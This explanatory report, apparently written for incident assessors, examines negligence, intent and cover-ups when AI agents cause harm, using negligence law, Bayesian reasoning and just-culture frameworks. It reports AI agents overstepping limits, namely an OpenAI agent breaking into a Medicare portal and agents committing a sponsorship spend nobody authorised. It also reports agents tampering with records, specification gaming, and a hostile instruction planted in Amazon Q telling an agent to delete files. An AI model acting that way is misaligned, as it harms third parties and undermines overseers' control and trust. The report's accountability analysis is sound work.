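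In some US courts, breaking a safety law can establish negligence by itself. None of this guidance is law, so departing from it is only evidence of negligence. PocketOS lost its data a week before the joint guidance came out, so nobody there could have consulted it. A claimant could still argue that the advice on permissions was not new, because giving an account only the access it needs has been a basic rule of computer security for decades.

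### An ordinary lapse at McDonald's

An exposure of McDonald's job applications in 2025 shows that a certificate is weaker evidence of care than it looks. Most McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a site built by Paradox.ai where a chatbot named Olivia collects applicants' details. On June 30, 2025, two security researchers told McDonald's and Paradox.ai that they had logged in as an administrator by entering "123456" as both the username and password. The account belonged to a test restaurant, but a second flaw let them open other applicants' records.

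Press reports put the exposure at either 64 million people or 64 million records. Carroll and Curry (2025) wrote in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants, a figure they seem to have taken from the serial number of their own test application, about 64,185,742. According to Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025), most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. So roughly 64 million records were reachable, but neither side has established how many people they concerned.

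The researchers downloaded only seven records, five of which included names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Paradox.ai says, based on its own records, that no other outsider used the account. If that is right, an applicant who sued for negligence would struggle to prove any damage, however poor the security was.

Paradox.ai's care was very poor. Closing an unused account is almost no burden, so the Hand formula hardly needs numbers here. The company concedes that it should have shut down the account, which nobody had logged in to since 2019. In the meantime it had tightened its password rules without applying them to this account, and its penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, had missed the second flaw.

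Yet Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Paradox.ai had announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. The company said it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time. Krebs also found stolen data showing that a Paradox.ai developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers. The company said few of the stolen passwords still worked, but the password reuse makes it harder to accept that the test account was an isolated oversight.

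*You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes one expert who said that a vendor and its customer should both check for default passwords, and that each often assumes the other will. Another expert placed the first duty on Paradox.ai, which controlled the account, but thought McDonald's should have demanded proof before launch that no default passwords remained.

The chatbot, Olivia, had nothing to do with the failure. An ordinary web form behind the same password would have exposed the same data. The researchers had also tried to manipulate Olivia but failed, apparently because it could give only preset replies.

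### Failures that are new to agents

The assessor can distinguish an ordinary lapse from a failure specific to agents by asking whether an ordinary program, or a careless temporary worker, with the same access would have been about as likely to cause the harm. If so, established security standards apply. PocketOS's lack of a recent outside backup is an ordinary lapse by this test. The agent's use of a credential meant for another purpose is a failure specific to agents, because an ordinary program would have stopped with an error.

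In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate described a failure of this newer kind, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming. The agency added that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced limits make unexpected actions more likely.

Precautions against such behaviour are less settled than rules about passwords, and a deployer may have little basis for estimating P. An assessor should therefore be slower to fault a company for failing to predict a particular shortcut. But credentials with narrow permissions and a separate backup limit the damage no matter why the agent deletes something.

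Not using an agent is also a precaution. The joint guidance, as the Australian Signals Directorate presents it online, advises organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks altogether. The dental-software company might have merged its duplicate records with a simple program that compared names, birth dates and phone numbers. If the program would have worked nearly as well, the burden of avoiding the agent was small. If the records were too messy for fixed rules, the company had a better reason to take the risk.

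### Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard"

Some legal scholars think agents need a standard of care of their own. Yao proposes one for developers, and despite the name "Reasonable Agent Standard", it judges how people designed the product and not whether the agent behaved reasonably. A developer would have to build in four things:

- Before any action that is irreversible, affects outsiders, or has serious financial or legal consequences, the agent describes it and waits for a person to confirm.
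- When people may rely on the agent's advice, the interface shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long or sensitive tasks, the system checks periodically that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer, whichever controls the logging, keeps records that reveal any tampering.

Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the goal but not the expense. A confirmation step would have let him decide whether to accept it.

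A court can check whether a company met this standard. An expert can establish from the code, logs and interface whether a confirmation step existed, without deciding how a reasonable AI would have behaved. Yao would also let courts draw an adverse inference from missing or self-serving logs, which would give companies a reason to keep good ones.

Yao acknowledges, however, that users may get used to confirmation requests and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions. In the worked example, approval stopped half of the bad deletions. If the colleague starts approving requests out of habit and stops only one in ten bad deletions, approval saves $1,000 at a P of 50%, which is a third of its burden.

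Yao's standard can also conflict with the Hand formula. At 5%, a dental-software company with a narrow credential and good backups could reasonably do without approval, but Yao would still expect the agent to ask before deleting clinics' records. The standard seems better suited to developers, who can build the approval step once for thousands of customers without knowing which of them have backups. A deployer knows its own systems, so it is fairer to judge it by the risk that remained after its other precautions.

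### Reading fault from an agent's design

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang propose using a system's characteristics as evidence about the people behind it, rather than prescribing features. The goals that developers gave the system are evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of the care they took. To assess care, the paper adopts the Hand formula and suggests using the system's own risk predictions to estimate the probability (P) and size (L) of the loss.

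This could supply numbers that an assessor would otherwise have to guess. Suppose the dental agent's log rated 9,000 of its 40,000 merges as doubtful. The agent produced those ratings before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight can't have influenced them. But if it produced them at night, moments before deleting the records, nobody had a chance to read them. The case against the company would then be that it failed to make the agent stop when it rated a merge as doubtful. The ratings also need checking for accuracy, because they are little use as a warning if the system marks a quarter of all harmless merges as doubtful.

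The paper goes too far in places on foreseeability. It suggests that a developer who trains a model on material describing a risk can't later claim ignorance of it, though it leaves the limits to the courts. Large language models are trained on much of the public internet, which describes almost every kind of accident, so the idea, applied literally, would make nearly any accident foreseeable to their developers.

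Mukherjee and Chang treat failure to test a system against deliberate attacks as strong evidence of carelessness, and they criticise safeguards that users can easily get round when better ones are feasible. They also cite research showing that weaknesses persist in models even after extensive testing. One successful attack is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless the claimant can identify a better safeguard the developer could have used.

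### Would the precaution have prevented the harm?

The claimant must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. *Operational Agency* leaves this question of factual causation outside its framework.

Both of Hand's cases are good models. In the barge case, he found that an attendant aboard the *Anna C* would not have stopped her from breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest about the lines. But an attendant would have noticed the leak and called for help, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat. Hand therefore counted the owner's carelessness against it only for the damage from the sinking.

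In the tug case, the evidence came from the masters of other tows. Four had sheltered that day, and the masters who testified had received the morning forecast or something like it. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of one of the two tugs admitted he would have taken shelter if he had heard it. Hand remarked that courts seldom get such good evidence of what impartial experts would have done.

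An assessor can look for the same kind of evidence in an agent case. A credential without deletion rights would have prevented the dental company's loss, assuming the agent had no other way to delete records. Backups would have prevented most of the harm, though not the deletion itself. It is harder to prove that requiring human approval would have prevented the deletion. If reviewers stop only half of bad deletions, the claimant cannot show from that figure alone that a reviewer would probably have stopped this one, even if the company was negligent not to require approval. Better evidence would be how long the reviewer spent on earlier requests, how many they refused, and whether colleagues who don't know the outcome approve the same request.

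The default password was only part of the cause at McDonald's. Carroll and Curry wrote that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have used the second flaw. Closing the test account would have kept the two researchers out, but it would not have stopped a franchise employee with a legitimate login. A finding that mentions only the password would not explain that risk.

### Repairs made afterwards

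Paradox.ai disabled the default password within an hour and 45 minutes of the researchers' message. In a US federal court, a claimant generally could not use that repair, or Railway's longer deletion delay, to prove negligence. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence restricts this use of later measures that would have made the earlier harm less likely.

The rule has exceptions. A claimant may use a later repair to prove that a precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes that. If Paradox.ai argued that it could not have closed the account without disrupting its customers, the claimant could show that it did close the account on the evening of June 30. The company could normally keep that evidence out by conceding that the repair was feasible. A claimant may also use a repair to contradict a witness, or to show who controlled the system if that is in dispute. State rules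 vary, and California courts have admitted evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases.

Rule 407 governs evidence in court, so an internal assessor can still learn from a repair. How long the repair took and what it cost are often the best available evidence of B. The decision to make the repair is much weaker evidence of whether the company should have acted sooner, because the incident gave the company a reason to raise its estimate of P.

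## Whether anyone intended harm or concealed it

A company can leave out an obvious precaution without anyone there intending harm. To establish intent, the assessor needs evidence of what people were trying to do. The assessor also needs to make a separate finding on whether anyone hid the failure afterwards.

### Four explanations for the same log

An AI agent may delete thousands of customer records because an outsider manipulated it, an insider sabotaged it, managers knowingly accepted the danger, or it pursued its task in a harmful way that nobody wanted. The outsider and the insider would have acted with malice. The managers would have been reckless if the risk was substantial and unjustified. Even if nobody wanted the harm or noticed the risk, someone may have been negligent.

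| Explanation | Evidence for it | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider manipulated the agent | Hostile instructions in something the agent read, or a software change that no employee made | The agent read the hostile text but acted for another reason |
| An insider sabotaged it | Rehearsal, unusual access, a false account afterwards | Somebody else used the insider's credentials |
| Managers accepted the danger | A warning they read, followed by a decision to go ahead | The warning described a much smaller risk |
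| The agent pursued its task harmfully | An ordinary instruction, steps that served it, similar behaviour when investigators rerun the task | Hostile instructions that nobody has found yet |

Motive is usually weak evidence of intent, though people tend to look for it first. Any large company has dozens of employees who missed a promotion, and almost none of them sabotage its systems. Evidence of preparation is much stronger, because people don't prepare for accidents. For example, an engineer might have tried out the deletion on a test system, or copied the customer list to a private drive the day before.

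Benefit is uncertain evidence of intent, because people gain from taking risks as well as from causing harm. The philosopher Antony Duff suggested asking whether the person would have considered the plan a failure if the harm had not happened. The malicious engineer at the dental-software company would have been disappointed to find the records intact in the morning, while the reckless one, who used the broad credential to save two days, would have been relieved.

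To judge whether a departure from routine matters, the assessor needs to know the person's routine, such as how often they worked at night or switched off alerts before. Records may have been deleted on an ordinary retention schedule, or the agent may have tampered with them, as agents at OpenAI did in at least 96 runs. Honest people get many things wrong in the first hours of an incident, so false statements are strongest as evidence when the speaker knew the truth, had time to think, and was talking to someone who would act on the answer.

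### The tampering with Amazon Q

Several explanations can be true of the same failure. In July 2025 an outsider got a hostile instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant with more than 900,000 installations. The instruction told the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. In a security bulletin, Amazon Web Services traced the intrusion to a credential with excessive permissions. The company said that a syntax error had stopped the instruction from running and that the incident had not affected customers' resources.

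The outsider's purpose is not clear from the instruction alone. Someone claiming to be the intruder told the news site 404 Media that the instruction was defective by design, as a warning about Amazon's security. A syntax error is consistent with that claim, but also with a saboteur who made a mistake and would rather not admit it. The intrusion was deliberate either way, but notes or trial runs from before the release might show which explanation is correct.

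By its own account, Amazon had an over-broad credential, and it shipped the hostile instruction to customers without noticing. The intruder's malice does not excuse these failures, because companies restrict credentials and check releases partly to keep out malicious strangers. American courts often take the same view when the risk of a third party's crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If the instruction had run, a customer could have accused the intruder of malice and Amazon of negligence. Since it apparently harmed nobody, a negligence claim would probably fail for lack of damage.

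### When a presumption of error should give way

Hanlon's razor gives the assessor a presumption of error but no way of telling how much evidence should overturn it. Bayes' rule supplies one:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding a piece of evidence if there was malice, divided by the chance of finding it if there was only an error. The figures in this example are invented.

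Suppose one in every 100 mass deletions like the one at the dental-software company is malicious and the rest are errors, so the prior odds of malice are 1 to 99. The investigators learn that the engineer switched off the nightly backup the day before the run. A saboteur would do that 60% of the time and an innocent engineer 3% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. They also learn that he deleted his work messages the next morning. Half of saboteurs would do that, but so would 5% of innocent engineers, because some people panic. The likelihood ratio for the deleted messages is therefore 10.

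| Evidence | Odds of malice to error | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Backup switched off | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Backup and messages, if independent | 200 to 99 | 67% |
| Backup and messages, if they often share an innocent cause | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| Backup and messages, counting the backup twice by mistake | 4,000 to 99 | 98% |

When to drop the presumption depends on what the assessor plans to do next. At a 17% probability of malice, it is already reasonable to secure the engineer's laptop and suspend his access to live data, since neither step accuses him of anything. At 67%, malice is more likely than not, which is the usual standard of proof in a civil case, although a court would want better support than estimated ratios. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a one-in-three chance of innocence is far too high for that.

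Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Suppose innocent engineers who switch off a backup are usually moving data to new storage, a job that often includes clearing out old messages. Perhaps 40% of them would also delete their messages, compared with 50% of saboteurs. That would reduce the second ratio from 10 to 1.25 and the probability of malice from 67% to 20%. The first ratio would also shrink if the investigators confirmed that the engineer was moving data that week.

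A cruder mistake is to count the same fact twice. The backup system's log and the automatic email it sent both record one act. An investigator who multiplied the odds of guilt by 20 for each would put the probability that the engineer was guilty at 98%, even though the second record added no new evidence. A large search can also make evidence seem stronger than it is. Among tens of thousands of messages, one will nearly always look sinister, so the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a search of an innocent person's mailbox would be to find at least one such message.

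The result also depends heavily on the prior probability of malice. The same two independent pieces of evidence bring the probability to 17% if one deletion in 1,000 is malicious, and to 96% if one in ten is. The calculation compares malice only with honest error. A reckless engineer might switch off a backup to make the job run faster, so ruling out an honest mistake does not prove sabotage.

### Wilful blindness

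Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects, and the law can treat it as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to look for patents without mentioning the copying.

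The second requirement makes this test stricter than the Model Penal Code's rule about high probability, and much stricter than constructive knowledge. A manager who never opens the shared mailbox may have constructive knowledge of the twelve deletions in the trial, but would be wilfully blind if, for example, they suspected that the agent was deleting genuine records and told the tester to stop sending results. Evidence of the deliberate step might include a cancelled test, an instruction to put nothing in writing, or a reviewer's brief that someone narrowed after reading an early draft.

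Silencing people who give warnings could be such a step. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. (This is not the Nguyen who studied mock jurors.) The dismissals are weak evidence until an assessor knows what the researchers reported, to whom and when, and what reason OpenAI gave for firing them.

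### Joseph Sullivan and the Uber breach

People hide unintended failures too, out of embarrassment or fear of a regulator, and the cover-up often involves different people from the failure. A cover-up is therefore poor evidence that the original failure was malicious, though it can show that someone knew how bad the failure looked.

The prosecution of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, concerned only the aftermath of a breach. Judge Margaret McKeown's appeal opinion and the trial judge's order, both reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), set out the evidence. On November 4, 2016, Sullivan testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating Uber's data security after a breach in 2014. Ten days later he received an email from an unknown sender, which led Uber to discover that hackers had downloaded the names and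 driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people in much the same way as in 2014.

According to trial testimony, Sullivan told one subordinate "This can't get out" and asked another, a company lawyer, how to fit the breach into Uber's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, although its usual maximum was $10,000. In return they signed an agreement stating that they had not taken or stored any data. The lawyer pointed out that this was false, and Sullivan told him the wording would stay.

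Sullivan later approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had exposed unencrypted data. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, which is knowingly concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in its *Order List* (2026) of June 29. That leaves the convictions in place but does not endorse the reasoning behind them.

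Sullivan made a serious argument on appeal that the jury should have been told that withholding information amounts to obstruction only if the defendant had a duty to disclose it. McKeown's opinion leaves that question open. Uber conceded that it had a duty to disclose, and the panel was sure that jurors who found Sullivan had withheld information to influence the investigation must also have found that he wilfully caused Uber to break that duty. Because the question remains open and the evidence against Sullivan went well beyond silence, the case does not establish that an employee who simply keeps quiet commits obstruction.

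### OpenAI's notice to Australia

OpenAI was slow to report a breach caused by one of its own agents in 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates using emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but the government said no personal information was involved.

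By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally, following a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) puts the breach on July 18, but the other accounts agree on June.)

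About 83 days passed between the breach and the email. Nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach during the first 54 days, so that period mainly raises a question about monitoring. OpenAI's security team knew at least 29 days before Australia did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable. He announced that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

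Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first but should have told those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports his explanation for the inbox, which was that staff had seen a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

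These explanations are self-interested but plausible, and the email supports them. It told the agency that an OpenAI model had found a way in, described what the model had read, and offered a briefing and evidence. Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without the email, so a company determined to hide it could have sent nothing.

The choice of a public tip-off inbox is only weak evidence for the less charitable reading, that OpenAI wanted a record of having given notice while attracting as little attention as possible. The inbox would suit that purpose, but security staff who report software flaws for a living would use it too. The delay is also only weak evidence. The Australian side was slow as well, taking nine days from the email to get the news to the prime minister's office.

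Nobody has published an order to keep the Medicare breach quiet, evidence of a payment for silence or a document that gives a false account of the breach. The jury in Sullivan's case had all three. Such evidence about the Medicare breach could still emerge, so the assessor should ask for OpenAI's messages between August 12 and September 10, and for earlier drafts of the email. It would matter if a draft described something worse than the final version did, or if someone decided to wait until an unrelated announcement was over. California's suit against OpenAI also alleges deception, but those allegations need separate proof.

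### Whether an agent can have a culpable intention

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its models had acted without malicious intent and were trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Both statements appear in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

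This would be a poor defence for a human intruder. The US federal computer crime statute covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A student who breaks into a school's computer for the exam answers intends the break-in, even if he likes the school. The agents likewise sought access as a means to an end. We can fairly say that an agent intends something in the limited sense that it chooses steps that serve a goal and changes them when they fail. Describing an agent this way helps people predict what it will do.

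Culpable intention requires a mind that could be guilty. Krook points out that the law currently treats an AI system as software or property, without such a mind. Whether some future system might have one is an open philosophical question, but an assessor can judge the people behind today's agents without answering it.

Much of the law depends on what someone intended, so a company could weaken its obligations by delegating work to software that has no intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose objective standards to prevent this. A court could treat the program as if it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require reasonable care from the people and organisations that design and use it. They reason that a company shouldn't owe others less care just because it has replaced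 a human agent with an artificial one.

Their approach suits negligence, which never depended on a guilty mind, but it fits criminal law less well. If a court pretended that an agent had intended harm and attributed that intention to an engineer, it would be punishing the engineer for an intention he never had. Krook proposes changing the offences instead. Users would face strict liability where a risk is common knowledge, people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards would face offences based on intent, and developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. He also considers holding agents themselves responsible but finds this impractical.

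None of these gaps excuses a saboteur. The dental-software engineer who chose the broad credential because he wanted the records gone intended the harm himself and used the agent to do it.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

The Straits Times' report on the Australian hearing, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), blames "a rogue OpenAI model" for the Medicare breach. Companies tend to prefer "misaligned", meaning that a system took actions its users did not intend. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues object to both words. They argue that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, and that an investigation that starts from the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it". They would rather say "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards.

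Their objection to the word "rogue" is reasonable, because a rogue employee defies the employer, so the word presents the company as another victim. Their chronology also includes a delay that no theory about the model can explain. OpenAI received another monitoring alert on July 19, and on July 20 it confirmed that its models had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Yet it did not shut down the research models until July 23. It stopped training and running them on July 25, and found one last version still active on July 29.

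But Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues also use loaded words. They label the late-May observation "Initial warning signs ignored" and the June 27 alert "Monitoring alert overridden". Ignoring a warning ordinarily means noticing it and setting it aside, which comes close to recklessness. The published evidence shows that a team saw the behaviour in May and that no shutdown followed, but it does not show what anyone concluded from the behaviour. An assessor should therefore be as wary of "ignored" as of "rogue".

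The model's behaviour was also part of the cause. The Medicare agent had an ordinary research task, unlike the agents in OpenAI's hacking tests. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into another. Most human researchers with the same assignment would have stopped or asked for help. ABC News reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, compared the agent to someone climbing a fence that was not particularly high, and stressed that nobody had asked it to. A company that fixed only the weak security could find the same tendency in its next deployment. Anthropic also came to see its models' tendencies as part of the cause of its own incidents.

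Finding that a model helped cause harm does not establish that it is to blame. Krook recounts the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in 2021 after he entered royal grounds with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Chail remained responsible for his actions, though the judge found that a chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

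Studying the model's behaviour can also reveal human decisions. Developers choose how to train a model, which tendencies to test for and which safeguards to apply. According to Information Age, the Medicare agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models, and someone at OpenAI presumably decided that. Instead of calling the agent "rogue", an incident report could therefore say that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal while researching medical spending, and that OpenAI was running it without those safeguards. An investigator can check both statements.

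## Judging the people involved

After ruling out malice, the assessor usually still has to judge the conduct of several people. One may have granted the agent's access, another approved the request and a third set the deadline. The size of the loss is poor evidence of how badly any of them behaved. For example, two engineers may give their agents the same excessive access, but only one agent deletes anything. If the employer dismisses that agent's engineer and never speaks to the other, it is punishing bad luck, since both engineers made the same mistake.

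David Marx, an engineer and lawyer whose 2001 paper helped spread just culture in American hospitals, uses the term "severity bias" for the tendency to judge people by the harm that followed their actions. He argues in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007) that people should answer for the risks they choose to take, whether or not harm follows. An assessor can check for this bias by finding everyone who gave an agent administrator access in the same month. If thirty other engineers did so and nobody objected, sanctioning only the engineer whose agent was involved in the failure is a response to the outcome.

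### Reason's decision tree

The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, set out a decision tree for grading unsafe acts. An accident usually involves several such acts, and the assessor takes each one through the tree separately:

1. **Did the person intend the act and its result?** If they intended both, this is sabotage or something like it, and probably too serious for the employer to handle alone.
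2. **Was the person impaired?** Reason asks about alcohol and drugs, and whether a medical condition explains their use. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 approaching Nairobi misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out below the height of the airfield. He had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason considers that reprehensible, but less so than taking drugs for fun.
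3. **Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure?** If so, the assessor asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking a good procedure may be reckless. If the procedure was wrong or unworkable, Reason calls the breach "system-induced".
4. **Would a comparable peer have done the same?** This is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The assessor imagines someone with similar qualifications and experience in the same position, seeing events as they unfolded. If that person would probably have acted no differently, blame is inappropriate. Otherwise, the assessor looks for poor training, poor selection or inexperience. If none of these explains the error, it may be negligent.
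5. **Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?** Reason asks this about people who have passed the substitution test. A history doesn't make the latest error more culpable, but it may be a reason for training or a different job.

James Reason estimates that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. He bases this on experience, not a count, so an assessor shouldn't treat it as a starting probability.

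The substitution test works best with real peers who see only what the engineer saw and do not know the outcome. James Reason also suggests asking peers whether they could be sure they would not have made a similar mistake. That question is too lenient on its own, because few honest people could be sure.

The test also misses bad practices that everyone shares. If every engineer at a company hands out administrator access, they all pass. Common practice may then excuse the individual, but it is evidence against the organisation that allowed it. Someone who passes is "blameless" in Reason's sense, which is a reason not to discipline them, but this doesn't settle the legal question because common practice is not a complete defence.

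### An engineer with a Friday deadline

Suppose an engineer at a payroll company learns on Thursday afternoon that she must move 6,000 employee records to a new system by noon on Friday. The AI agent she is using keeps stopping because it lacks permission. Company policy forbids giving an agent administrator access without the security team's approval, which takes three working days. She grants the access anyway, intending to withdraw it in the morning. Overnight, the agent deletes the old records before the new system has accepted them.

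She intended to grant the access but not to lose the records, and she had taken no drink or drugs. (She was in her fourteenth hour of work. Reason's question about impairment covers only substances, but fatigue still matters when the assessor asks what a peer would have done in her place, and who set her hours.)

She knew the policy, so the result depends on whether it was workable. Approval took three days, and she needed it overnight. If there was no faster route and her manager refused to move the deadline, the breach was system-induced. If the security team answered emergency requests within an hour, and she knew this but didn't submit one, her conduct was possibly reckless.

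Her conduct is only "possibly" reckless because she may have thought the policy was a formality. A legal finding of recklessness would need evidence that she saw the danger behind the rule, such as a message telling a colleague she hoped the agent wouldn't delete anything.

Now suppose nobody had told her about the policy. The assessor gives the same task to five engineers with similar experience. If four grant administrator access, she passes the substitution test. If all five stop and ask for help, the assessor has to find out why she did not.

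### When incompetence leads back to the employer

Reason gives the example of a technician who fails the substitution test but deserves little blame. His faulty wiring contributed significantly to the 1988 Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. He was hardworking and keen to do a good job, but he was largely self-taught and had picked up bad habits without proper training or supervision. A well-trained technician would have done the work differently, but the inquiry found that the underlying problems lay with the system.

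The payroll engineer would be in a similar position if the company had moved her from designing web pages two weeks earlier and put her in charge of live data without instruction. The assessor should then compare her training with the skills the job required, and find out who assigned her, what they checked, and whether she said she lacked those skills. If she had claimed experience she did not have, she would bear more of the responsibility.

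This is consistent with the rule in *Vaughan v. Menlove* that doing one's best is no defence. Courts use that rule to decide whether someone has to compensate a victim, while Reason's tree helps an employer decide whether to punish, train or reassign an employee. Punishing this engineer would not teach her how permissions work.

### An approver with 400 requests a day

An approver at the same company receives 400 requests a day from its agents. Under the company's rules, he must read each request and its attached plan, which takes about 90 seconds. Reading all of them would take ten hours, but his shift lasts eight. The log shows that he spends six seconds on a typical request. One afternoon he approves the deletion of a live payroll table.

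He broke the rule hundreds of times a day, but nobody could have followed it, so the breach was system-induced. He probably did not consciously accept the risk of this deletion. Reason describes how people for whom an incorrect action has become a habit run risks "in a largely thoughtless and automatic fashion". To apply the substitution test, the company could put a few dangerous requests in a simulated queue and count how many his colleagues approve when working at the same pace.

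If the company dismissed him, he would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and his replacement would face the same 400 requests. Retraining him would not help much either. Reason cites the psychologist Willem Albert Wagenaar's observation that training in risk appraisal has little value once the wrong action has become a habit. The company would do better to cut the number of requests, perhaps by requiring approval only before an agent does something irreversible.

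The approver would be more to blame if he had received only fifteen requests a day and still spent six seconds on each, if he had written a script that approved everything, or if the security team had warned him about this agent that morning. The assessor should also ask whether he had told his manager that he could not read the requests. If he had, the manager knew that the approval step was not working.

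### Marx's three classes

Marx's scheme is simpler than Reason's tree and links each kind of conduct to a response. He recommends coaching for at-risk behaviour and punishment for reckless behaviour. University of Utah Health, which uses an adapted version, summarises the responses as console, coach and sanction. The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | What it means | Example | Response |
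|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | The person did something inadvertently | An engineer clicks on the wrong role in a menu | Console the engineer and redesign the menu |
| At-risk behaviour | The person takes a shortcut, believing it is acceptable | An engineer reuses an administrator credential because it has never caused trouble | Coach the engineer and make the safe route quicker |
| Reckless behaviour | The person chooses to put others in harm's way | An engineer knows that an agent deleted live records last week, and restores its access to save an hour | Punish the engineer, even if nothing goes wrong this time |

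The payroll engineer's conduct was at-risk if she thought the shortcut was harmless. The approver's conduct was also at-risk, because he had drifted into a habit that everyone tolerated. Marx says nurse managers would name at-risk behaviour, not error or recklessness, as the biggest contributor to harm. He expects people to drift towards shortcuts, so he wants managers to correct them before an accident.

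The boundary between at-risk and reckless behaviour is less firm than the table suggests, because Marx lets the local culture help decide it. Everyone agrees that a surgeon who skips scrubbing before an operation is reckless, but doctors on their rounds cleaned their hands only about half the time and nobody sanctioned them. Marx says an organisation may declare a shortcut reckless, but it then has to act on every breach, because employees will "call their bluff". A company that had ignored breaches of its access policy for a year could not fairly call the next one reckless just because it ended badly.

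This makes sense for discipline, because people deserve to know the rules their employer actually enforces. It would be a poor basis for a legal finding, because if every engineer at a company were lax, none would count as reckless. Marx has also changed his categories. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), he had four in 2001, including "negligent conduct", and five by 2019. An assessor who uses his terms should therefore say which version they come from.

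### Reviews that leave out blame

Google's *Postmortem Culture* is a standard guide to blameless review. It is a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. A postmortem records the incident, its impact, what people did to limit the damage, the root causes and the actions that should prevent a repeat. Teams agree in advance which events require one. Common triggers include any monitoring failure and any loss of data, so the payroll deletion would qualify.

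The reviewers ask why someone had incomplete or incorrect information rather than whether that person behaved badly, because people who fear punishment stop reporting problems. The chapter of the same name in Google's companion workbook adds that publicly shaming individuals makes a team risk-averse and may lead people to hide facts. In one of its examples, a staff member prolongs an outage because they missed a training course. The reviewer suggests that nobody should go on call before finishing the course, rather than asking the manager why the staff member missed it.

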